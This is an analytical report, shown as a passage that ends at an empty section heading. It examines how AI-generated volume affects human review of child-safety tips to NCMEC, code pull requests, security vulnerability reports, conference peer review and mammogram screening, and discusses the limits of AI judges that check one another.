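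Reports that nobody can act on may create little work for investigators, but these distorted the public figures. NCMEC first counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, and many news stories cited such figures as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that none of Amazon's 380,000 reports in the first half of the year involved AI-generated material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now puts the year's total of AI-linked reports at more than 400,000. Without the retracted reports, the CyberTipline's total for the year would be about 20.2 million instead of 21.3 million.

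Checking the matches before reporting them would have taken Amazon relatively little work. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all of them would take about 6,100 hours, or four people working full time for a year. Amazon had to do this review anyway after sending the reports. It now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

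### Complaints about Meta's tips

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of the total. On 12 February 2026, Sergeant Benjamin Zwiebel, who investigates online crimes against children for New Mexico's justice department, testified in the state's lawsuit against the company. He said many of the tips his unit received from Meta were "junk". He also described Meta as unhelpful in addressing cybercrime (Hughes, 2026, *Meta not helpful on cybercrimes, New Mexico justice official says*).

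Meta disputes that it is unhelpful. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley on 19 May, Meta (2026) said it received over 9,000 emergency requests from US authorities in 2024 and resolved them in 67 minutes on average. It also said it had made more than 100 technical improvements to its child-safety reporting since May 2024. But fast answers to emergency requests don't show that the tips Meta sends on its own initiative are useful.

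Zwiebel's employer was suing Meta, so this testimony alone would be weak evidence, but NCMEC made similar complaints in a letter to Grassley on 16 March. NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about child sex trafficking and online enticement (contacting a child in order to commit a sexual offence). Police could not pursue many of these reports. According to the Washington Times (2026), investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because they contained too little information to open an investigation. The newspaper gives these percentages while discussing enticement and trafficking, so they may not apply to Meta's other reports.

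Meta's letter responds to most of NCMEC's specific complaints:

| NCMEC's complaint | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Software that estimates users' ages causes false positives | Reports now explain the software, include users' profile text, and have a label for users who say they are adults |
| Some reports contain violent content unrelated to child abuse | A fault in how Meta grouped files caused this, and the company has fixed it |
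| Reports are duplicated or split into fragments | Wider scanning of Instagram caused a temporary surge in mid-2025, which Meta has fixed |
| Enticement and trafficking reports vary in quality | Meta has added technical and location data, and at least 30 messages of conversation to text-based reports |

AI can detect a possible crime but leave police to find the evidence. Meta's software sometimes classifies a user who claims to be an adult as probably a child, and Meta then reports sexual conversations with that user. Police told Meta they could not get a court's authorisation to request the account records because its reports did not explain why it believed the user was a child. A classifier's high score may be a good reason for Meta to send a report, but a judge needs facts to assess.

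Meta also says NCMEC made the surge worse. In September 2025, the two organisations introduced a category for less serious sexual conversations, which NCMEC was supposed to pass on for information only. In January 2026, Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending these reports directly to the task forces. According to Meta, fixing the error meant the task forces received about 45% fewer reports about matters other than abuse images and videos. Some of the tips that annoyed Zwiebel could have been sent to investigators because of this error, since the testimony came only weeks after the discovery.

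Neither Meta's letter nor the committee's summary of NCMEC's letter gives the share of Meta's reports that a person checks before the company sends them, so it is hard to tell how far automation is to blame for incomplete reports. Both people and software can send complete reports or leave out details that investigators need, such as a location.

### When police need a warrant

If nobody at the platform has looked at a reported file, police may need a search warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. When a platform's employee has already opened a file, police can generally look at the same file without a warrant because they are only repeating a private search. Courts disagree about whether police can also open a file without a warrant when software flagged it but nobody at the platform opened it.

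In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform viewed it before reporting it. Other courts have held that a hash match to known abuse material is enough for the government to open the file without a warrant. Where the question is unsettled, an officer may get a warrant anyway, since a court could later exclude evidence obtained without one.

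NCMEC can't check the file for the police either. Another appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, so the same limits apply to it. A file can therefore reach an investigator without anyone at the platform or NCMEC having looked at it. Platforms also often don't indicate whether someone viewed a file, so NCMEC has to treat it as unviewed.

In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024) give the example of a detective's typical morning. The detective spends 15 minutes closing three reports about the same well-known meme, an image of a naked child that people share as a joke. The image is illegal, but the child is not in danger and the people sharing it are not a priority. The next report contains a file that nobody at the platform has opened, so the detective gets a warrant to open it and finds the same meme.

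Suppose it takes a moderator 20 seconds to view a file and an officer two hours to get a warrant. If more than one in 360 unviewed reports led to a warrant application, having moderators view them all would take less time than applying for the warrants. But the platform would have to pay its moderators for the viewing, while the time saved would be the police's. The platform also has a good reason not to make staff look at abuse material that software has already recognised.

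More accurate software would not remove this step under the 2021 ruling, which depends on whether a person viewed the file. NCMEC also cannot simply tell platforms to view every file. Courts have so far treated platforms' searches as private because they are voluntary. If NCMEC or the police directed those searches, a court might consider the platform a government agent and exclude what the platform found. The Stanford Internet Observatory explains that this risk makes NCMEC reluctant even to write down best practices for reporting.

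Some platforms also attach chat logs that no employee has read, so an officer may need a warrant to read them.

### Other reasons for the increase

A change in the law explains much of the growth in some kinds of report. The REPORT Act, which took effect in 2024, requires companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse material. Companies' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Shehan attributes this rise to the Act and says the newer figures give a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to report only voluntarily. Reports of enticement rose by 158% between 2024 and 2025, to 1.4 million.

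Automation probably also contributed to the rise in reports, because companies have to report only what they know about. A company that scans more conversations finds more that it has to report, and a cautious one may treat every flag as knowledge it must act on. Meta says its enticement reports surged partly because of the REPORT Act, but it also expanded its scanning of Instagram. To separate the two causes, researchers could compare companies that expanded their scanning after the Act with companies that did not, since all of them had the same new duty.

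The total number of reports fell 41%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025. This is partly because NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle related reports in 2024, for example when thousands of people share the same meme. Yiota Souras of NCMEC told Congress that a bundle still contains information on every user and incident, and that only Meta was using the feature. Wider encryption of private messages may also have reduced what companies can detect.

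Bundling saves police time if one officer can deal with a viral image once. But the total number of reports is a poor measure of how that time has changed, because a bundle of a thousand memes and a conversation between an adult and a child each count as one report. Enticement and trafficking made up about 7% of all reports in 2025, but these reports probably account for a larger share of the work, because an officer has to read the conversation and often establish the user's age.

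### Better reports and more investigators

Many reports fail because they leave out information that the platform has. X.AI, the company that runs the chatbot Grok, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025, and more than 90% were originally unusable because they contained too little information about the user. After NCMEC complained to X.AI's sister company, X Corp., X.AI resent them all with more details, including locations, without having to make its software better at recognising abuse.

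The share of reports from Grindr, a dating app, that included any location information fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. Without an internet address, an otherwise accurate report can be useless because the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) doesn't know which police force to send it to.

The Stanford Internet Observatory recommends that platforms automatically fill in the fields investigators need most, such as the uploaded file, the upload time and the address it came from. It says an organisation other than NCMEC should publish the list, to avoid the constitutional problem. The Observatory also wants the Supreme Court to settle whether a hash match is enough for police to open a file without a warrant.

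Better triage tools could save time even if the reports stayed the same. Grossman and colleagues describe a detective who spends 30 minutes on a report before realising that another platform had reported the same suspect weeks earlier under a nearly identical username. Software could link such reports automatically. NCMEC already uses hashing to recognise files its staff have seen before. Of the files companies sent in 2025, 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique, so hashing spares its analysts much repeated viewing.

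Grassley began an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, and in August NCMEC said that all eight had significantly improved their reports. TikTok sends far less irrelevant content, and Grindr has promised to resend about 54,000 reports with more location information. These changes followed public pressure from a Senate committee, which gave the companies a reason to care about burdens that had previously fallen on others. NCMEC's assessment doesn't show whether investigators now spend fewer hours on reports.

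Task forces may well spend more hours on investigations if reports improve. An officer can close a report with no suspect or location in minutes, whereas a report that identifies a suspect may start an investigation that takes weeks. Those hours would be more useful, but task forces would still need people to do the work. The Stanford researchers recommend more money for NCMEC's technical staff and systems, and say it should not come out of the task forces' budgets.

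Congress could also charge platforms for each report or fine them for bad ones. This would give platforms a reason to check reports more carefully, but also a reason to search less. They have no legal duty to look for abuse, and searching less would leave them with fewer reports to be charged or fined for.

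## Do code review, security reports and peer review show the same pattern?

Platforms that scan for child abuse use AI to find more cases in existing material, and security researchers use it to find flaws in programs that people wrote years ago. AI can also write code and scientific papers, which adds to the amount of material that needs review in those fields. Reviewers there can be overwhelmed even if nobody screens anything more closely than before.

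An old program contains a limited number of flaws, so reports of them may eventually run out, but the number of papers AI can write has no obvious limit. Delay is also riskier for security reports than for code review, because new code does no harm while it waits for review, but a flawed program is already in use and attackers may find the flaw before anyone reads the report.

### Twice as many code changes at one company

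Software developers usually propose changes through *pull requests*, which are requests to merge new code into a shared program. A colleague normally reads the code before it is merged. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

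The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to cover. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives roughly the following numbers, with the company's starting total set to 100.

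| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Human review increased, as the Jevons argument predicts, with people reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers checked many of these, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

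Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, so this does not prove that review became a formality. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reading each one as carefully as before would have taken longer.

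Waiting times rose as well. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got a human comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The wait for all pull requests recovered sooner, because the company sent a smaller share of them through careful human review and eventually let AI approve some on its own.

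He and colleagues also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after controlling for size, author and month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that they were slow to review rather than badly written. But the pull requests that the company labels as AI-written may also involve harder tasks.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, so there was no sudden increase in obvious faults. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to using AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects. Developers gained much less from AI when working on the company's older code.

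### Why releases grow more slowly than code

A company can merge more code without giving its customers more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

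The paper attributes this narrowing to bottlenecks in human work, such as reviewing code and launching apps. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. A value this far below one means extra code adds little unless people also do more of the work that follows.

The study does not show that review is the bottleneck, because it does not measure the time people spend reviewing. Its results for separate tools show where the gains shrink:

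| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

A reviewer normally sees code only after the developer opens a pull request. With autocomplete, almost all of the narrowing happens before that point, so slow review can't explain it. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code. With agents, a large drop comes after the pull request. A shortage of reviewers could explain that drop, but so could a shortage of time for testing, or teams that keep to a monthly release and put more changes into each one.

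Demirer and colleagues found another limit in how much people use new apps. Developers have been publishing more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. If few people want the additional apps, faster review would not make the extra code much more valuable.

### When AI reviews the code

Teams can also use AI for the review itself, which reduces the effort of first assessing a pull request. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. After a project adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, its maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each, or about 25% more comments in total.

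This looks like a rebound effect, since a tool meant to save reviewers' time was followed by more submissions. Human contributors sent many more pull requests immediately after the tool arrived, but later sent fewer than contributors to comparable projects without it. Pull requests from bots kept growing in number and size. A project that adopts an AI reviewer may well start using AI to write code at about the same time, in which case the reviewer did not cause all of the growth. People's pull requests also merged sooner when the tool had reviewed them, so the tool may have made each review easier while increasing the number of reviews.

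A heavy workload can be a reason for adopting AI review as well as a result of it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 82% had used AI for review. Interviews suggested that teams often adopted it because they already had too many pull requests. The tools also create some work, since 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

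*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, even though skipping review might be more reasonable for experts changing their own code.

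Reviewers may also be paying less attention to code that people write themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell both for pull requests with signs of AI use and for those without, though some of those without probably contained AI code that the researchers could not detect. If reviewers are in fact commenting less on human-written code too, studies that compare the two groups today will understate how much AI has changed review.

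### Twice as many security flaws

Security specialists record publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

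Each record can create work for the software's maintainers, who have to fix the flaw, and for every organisation that uses the software, which has to decide how urgently to install the fix. The work for these organisations does not grow in proportion to the number of records. Microsoft issued 1,415 security advisories in October, up from about 100 a month before June, but a company that installs Microsoft's monthly update gets many of the fixes at once.

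Attackers exploit only 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck says is steady. But the number of published flaws is growing, so if the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to 1,400.

Other counts suggest slower growth. The journalist Martin Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports findings by Cisco's security researchers that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. The counts differ because each organisation has its own sources and standard of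 proof.

At VulnCheck's rate, a security team that investigated every flaw would look at about 70 for each one that attackers use. It can't ignore the other 69, because nobody knows in advance which they are, and some may be harmless only because people fixed them quickly. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises teams to set priorities by evidence of attacks, how exposed their own systems are and how much a breach would harm them, none of which a severity score alone includes.

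Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. This seems plausible for programs that rarely change. But developers are adding new code faster than before, and it will contain flaws too.

### Reports outpace fixes

The AI company Anthropic publishes figures that show where AI-found flaws pile up. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

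| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

People had checked only a sixth of the possible flaws. Anthropic calls human triage the step that limits the pace, although it has hired six firms to do it. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers, partly because of limited capacity and partly because some were duplicates. Maintainers also received 3,225 reports without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked findings.

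Sources disagree on the number of fixes. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The dashboard's figure of 629 fixes may be higher because the ledger withholds many details until a set period has passed. VulnCheck also treats all 37,966 findings as reports, although most never reached a maintainer. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and judged the criticism only partly justified.

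On either count, reports are arriving much faster than fixes. A message on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's totals for 22 May, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws. Over the next five and a half months, they received about 650 reports a month and fixed about 100 flaws a month, so the number of unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Fixes always lag behind reports, so some of this gap will close later. But if reports keep arriving at this pace, maintainers would have to fix flaws more than six times as fast to stop the gap from growing.

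The totals cover 680 projects, an average of seven to eight reports each. That can be a lot of work, because a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix, according to Techzine, and many maintainers are volunteers who also receive reports from other people using AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only about 0.5% of the year's CVE records.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company now considers how many reports a project already has, as well as how severe each flaw is. Anthropic also covers part of the cost of review by paying firms to check findings first, whereas platforms leave most of that cost to NCMEC and the police.

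Maintainers also reject reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos. VulnCheck notes that only one was a confirmed vulnerability, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. More recently, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

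These results look very different from those of the outside firms, which confirmed 94% of findings. Curl is a single project, and experts have been searching its code for years. The firms also use a broader definition, which counts a flaw as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. A duplicate still takes a maintainer time to read and leads to no improvement.

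In October, Anthropic introduced a free scanning service that projects have to sign up for, which gives maintainers some control over how many reports they receive. VulnCheck objects that maintainers still have to check the reports themselves. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the AI-written reports maintainers receive have gone from mostly worthless to high quality. As with reports to the police, better quality may not reduce the total work, because each real flaw needs a fix, tests and a new release.

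### More papers and shorter reviews

Scientific journals and conferences have more papers to judge because AI makes papers easier to write. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites research showing that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after ChatGPT's release. The research compares submissions before and after the release, so other causes may have contributed to the increase.

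The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, and Gan used them to measure reviewers' effort.

| ICLR | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 1,565 | 19,474 |
| Reviews written | 4,764 | 75,859 |
| Reviews per paper | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Average length of a review | 404 words | 439 words |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.62 |

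ICLR has kept the number of reviews per paper at about four since 2021, partly by recruiting authors as reviewers. Since 2025, every submission has needed an author who registers to review, so more papers bring in more reviewers.

Reviews got shorter after 2022, when they averaged 507 words, and reviewers became less sure of their assessments. Both changes suggest that the conference kept up its number of reviews but their quality fell somewhat, perhaps because it relied on less experienced reviewers.

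AI is unlikely to explain all of this. Most of the fall in confidence had happened by the 2023 conference, whose reviewers wrote their reports in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Machine learning was growing quickly anyway. The change in review length also depends on the starting year, since a paper in 2026 received about 1,700 words of review in total, less than in 2022 but well above the figure of about 1,200 in 2019. Length is also a weak measure of care, especially now that reviewers can use AI to write.

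### When AI screening shortens a journal's queue

Bichler and Gopal model a journal that receives genuine papers, *flawed* papers with technical errors or invented results, and *marginal* papers, which are correct but add almost nothing to knowledge. Screening submissions with AI removes some flawed papers and spares reviewers some routine work, but it can't remove marginal papers because they contain no errors.

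The average time a paper spends in review is

*T* = 1/(*μ* − *M*)

where *μ* is the number of papers reviewers can handle in a year and *M* is the number that reach them. Unlike the earlier waiting-time formulas, this one includes the review itself. The time depends only on the gap between the two numbers. AI widens the gap by raising *μ* and by removing papers from *M*, while cheap writing narrows it by adding papers. Review therefore gets faster only if the capacity that AI frees is greater than the load from the additional papers that reach reviewers.

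Suppose a journal gets 108 submissions a year, of which 72 are genuine, 24 flawed and 12 marginal. Its reviewers can handle 120, so they have spare capacity for 12 and a review takes a month. The journal then buys an AI tool that screens out half of the flawed papers and saves enough routine work for reviewers to handle 132. This frees room for 24 papers, 12 from the screening and 12 from the added capacity. Now suppose that papers become easier to write and submissions rise by 45, or about 42%.

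| Situation | Papers reaching reviewers | Papers they can handle | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 108 | 120 | 30 days |
| AI screening, same submissions | 96 | 132 | 10 days |
| 45 more, all flawed | 118.5 | 132 | 27 days |
| 45 more, 25 flawed and 20 marginal | 128.5 | 132 | 104 days |
| 45 more, all marginal | 141 | 132 | Backlog keeps growing |

If all the new papers are flawed, half of them get past the tool, and the extra load of 22.5 papers just fits into the 24 places that AI freed. If 20 are marginal, the extra load is 32.5 papers, and a review takes more than three times as long as it did without AI. The tool works equally well in both cases, but more of the new papers in the first case have the kind of fault it can detect.

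A journal should therefore find out its ratio of marginal papers to flawed ones before it buys a tool. In the model, this ratio mainly determines how useful sorting papers by importance is compared with checking them for errors. AI that helps authors avoid errors could even make an error checker less useful, because weak papers would arrive without detectable faults.

In their model, Bichler and Gopal allow for authors who stop sending flawed papers because they expect the tool to catch them, which would shorten the queue further. They also assume that the tool never rejects a sound paper. In an experiment they describe, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A journal that screened papers this way would reject many sound papers or use the time it saved to handle appeals.

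The model also assumes a fixed number of reviewers. This is reasonable for a journal over a few months, but an organiser can sometimes recruit reviewers almost as fast as papers arrive, as ICLR has done.

### Do automatic tests help reviewers keep up?

Code is easier to check than most scientific papers because a computer can run it. Software teams commonly test each pull request automatically, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out by hand whether a change breaks something. Gan's equation for the share of output that an organisation can check implies that extra volume does less damage when machines can do more of the checking.

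The evidence fits this idea loosely. The software company handled three times as many pull requests without having to undo a larger share of them. But it kept up largely by reducing human review, and He and colleagues did not measure how many faults its automatic tests caught. Open-source maintainers can run tests too, yet their backlog of security flaws keeps growing. A computer can often confirm that a flaw makes a program crash, but a person still has to decide whether the flaw is dangerous and whether a proposed fix would break anything else. The company also paid its reviewers and could add more of them, while volunteer maintainers have less time than paid staff, so the difference between the two may have little to do with testing.

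Gan looked for the same contrast within ICLR. About 52% of submissions report benchmark results, which someone could in principle check by rerunning the code, and about 12% rest on mathematical proofs, which a person has to read. The correlation between review scores and later citations fell by about the same amount for both, from 0.56 to 0.37 for benchmark papers and from 0.55 to 0.38 for proofs. It should have fallen less for benchmark papers if being checkable made them easier to review well.

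This isn't evidence against automatic checking, because ICLR's reviewers read both kinds of paper and don't rerun the code. A conference could test automatic checking more fairly by rerunning the code of randomly chosen benchmark papers before review, then comparing the time reviewers needed and the errors they missed between these papers and the other benchmark papers.

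## Can review capacity grow, or can AI do the checking?

An organisation with a review backlog can let software settle some cases, give its reviewers better tools, accept fewer cases or train more people. Some of these work much faster than others. A hospital can change a software setting in an afternoon, but a radiologist in the United States needs about nine years of training after college.

### Letting AI close cases alone

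Software saves the most expert time when it closes a case without anyone looking at it. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European approval for software that does this with screening mammograms. The software reports the mammograms it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The approval covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms. According to MedTech Dive, the rollout will follow each country's guidelines, and Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the software right away.

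The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Vara says it meets this requirement with a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading everything from that site. People therefore oversee the software's overall performance instead of checking each case.

Vara's announcement gives no miss rate for this use. The large German study by Eisemann and colleagues, which the company funded, tested a different arrangement, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram. Studies of other software give a rough idea of the risk. In the Norwegian study, radiologists had found 15 cancers among the roughly 55,000 examinations with the lowest AI scores, or 2.7 per 10,000. The Swedish trial's interim results imply about 2 per 10,000. Landes gives a figure of 3 per 10,000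 low-risk cases in *America's Largest Public Hospital System Says AI Could Replace Radiologists*.

German radiologists spent 39 seconds on each mammogram that the software had tagged as normal. Reading 10,000 such mammograms twice would take about 217 hours. At 3 cancers per 10,000, that is about 72 hours for each cancer found. A programme with too few radiologists might well find more cancers by spending those hours on other patients.

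Such rare misses are also hard to monitor. Doctors discover a missed cancer only when it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, which may be two years away. A site that cleared 10,000 mammograms a year would have about three misses on average, and if the software got worse and missed six, the increase would be hard to tell from chance. Checking a sample would not help much, because 1,000 cleared mammograms would contain only 0.3 missed cancers on average. A content platform can learn a lot from auditing 400 decisions because its software makes mistakes far more often.

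American rules do not yet allow hospitals to replace radiologists with AI. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Radiology Business reported that Katz would begin once regulations permit it, and that he sees a chance to save on radiologists, who have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown. The Doctors Council (2026), whose members work in those hospitals, said it was "deeply disappointed". AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful.

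US regulators have so far given more encouragement to software that drafts reports. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes an Aidoc program that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays. A competitor announced the same designation for its software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up FDA review of a product but does not allow its sale. A radiologist would still have to check each preliminary report, so these programs would reduce the time radiologists spend on each case but not the number of cases they review.

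Liability could matter as much as accuracy. Seth argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* that without a radiologist, nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake. The hospital, the care provider and the software vendor could each blame the others, and vendors already disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. The legal problem is real, though Seth has an interest in radiologists keeping their jobs because he is an executive at a company that makes software for them.

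By a rough calculation, liability could cancel out the savings. Suppose one American radiologist spent 39 seconds on each of 10,000 low-risk mammograms. This would take 108 hours and cost about $27,000 at the average salary. If AI-only reading missed three more cancers, the hospital would lose money if each miss cost it more than $9,000 on average. A 2% chance of a $500,000 claim for each miss would cost it an average of $10,000. A malpractice insurer might also charge more for AI-only screening because it would have almost no record of claims on which to base its premium.

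### When AI models check each other

An organisation could also have several AI models judge each case and close it if they agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Hill cites, tested nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 questions in the main test, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

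A formula from survey statistics converts the judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if *φ* is 0, and as one if *φ* is 1. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, at which nine judges count as about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges would then count as only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

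The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

If an organisation with a panel like this closed every case on which the models agreed, its staff would still have to review 68% of the cases, and 29 errors per thousand cases would get through unreviewed. Disagreement was more useful as a warning, because the majority was right only 63% of the time when the models disagreed. A person should review those cases.

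Kohli tried several remedies with little success. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and the two models whose errors matched most closely came from Anthropic and Google. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Giving more weight to the more accurate models, or using an established method for combining unreliable votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

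These results come from classification and comparison tasks, and models may share fewer errors when they review code or long reports. Kohli also chose many questions on which people disagree, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Even on the questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, though, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

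The models in that experiment are also old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having them pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

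Adding weaker models made a panel more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which raised the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, versus 93.3% for the three newer models alone. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% versus 68.0%.

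Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the models share. People would have to supply those answers, but would not have to supply many more as the number of cases grew.

### Checks that a machine can finish

Some claims can be checked by fixed rules, and a machine that applies those rules will not miss an error just because the model that made the claim missed it. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not verify all the computer calculations. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof in a form that a computer could verify step by step, finishing in 2014.

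A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a small set of logical rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so AI can write much longer proofs without giving the person much more to check.

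Automated software tests are less conclusive because they cover only the situations that someone thought to test, but they still take over part of the reviewer's job. In Gan's example, machines do 20% of the checking. When the volume of work doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the remaining checking, and the share checked falls from 60% to 40%. If machines could do 60% of the checking, the organisation would check 70% of the doubled volume (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7) without hiring anyone, a larger share than before the increase.

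Much of the work described in the earlier sections has no such rules. For example, no formal procedure settles whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour or whether an insult between friends is abuse.

### Tools that speed up the reviewer

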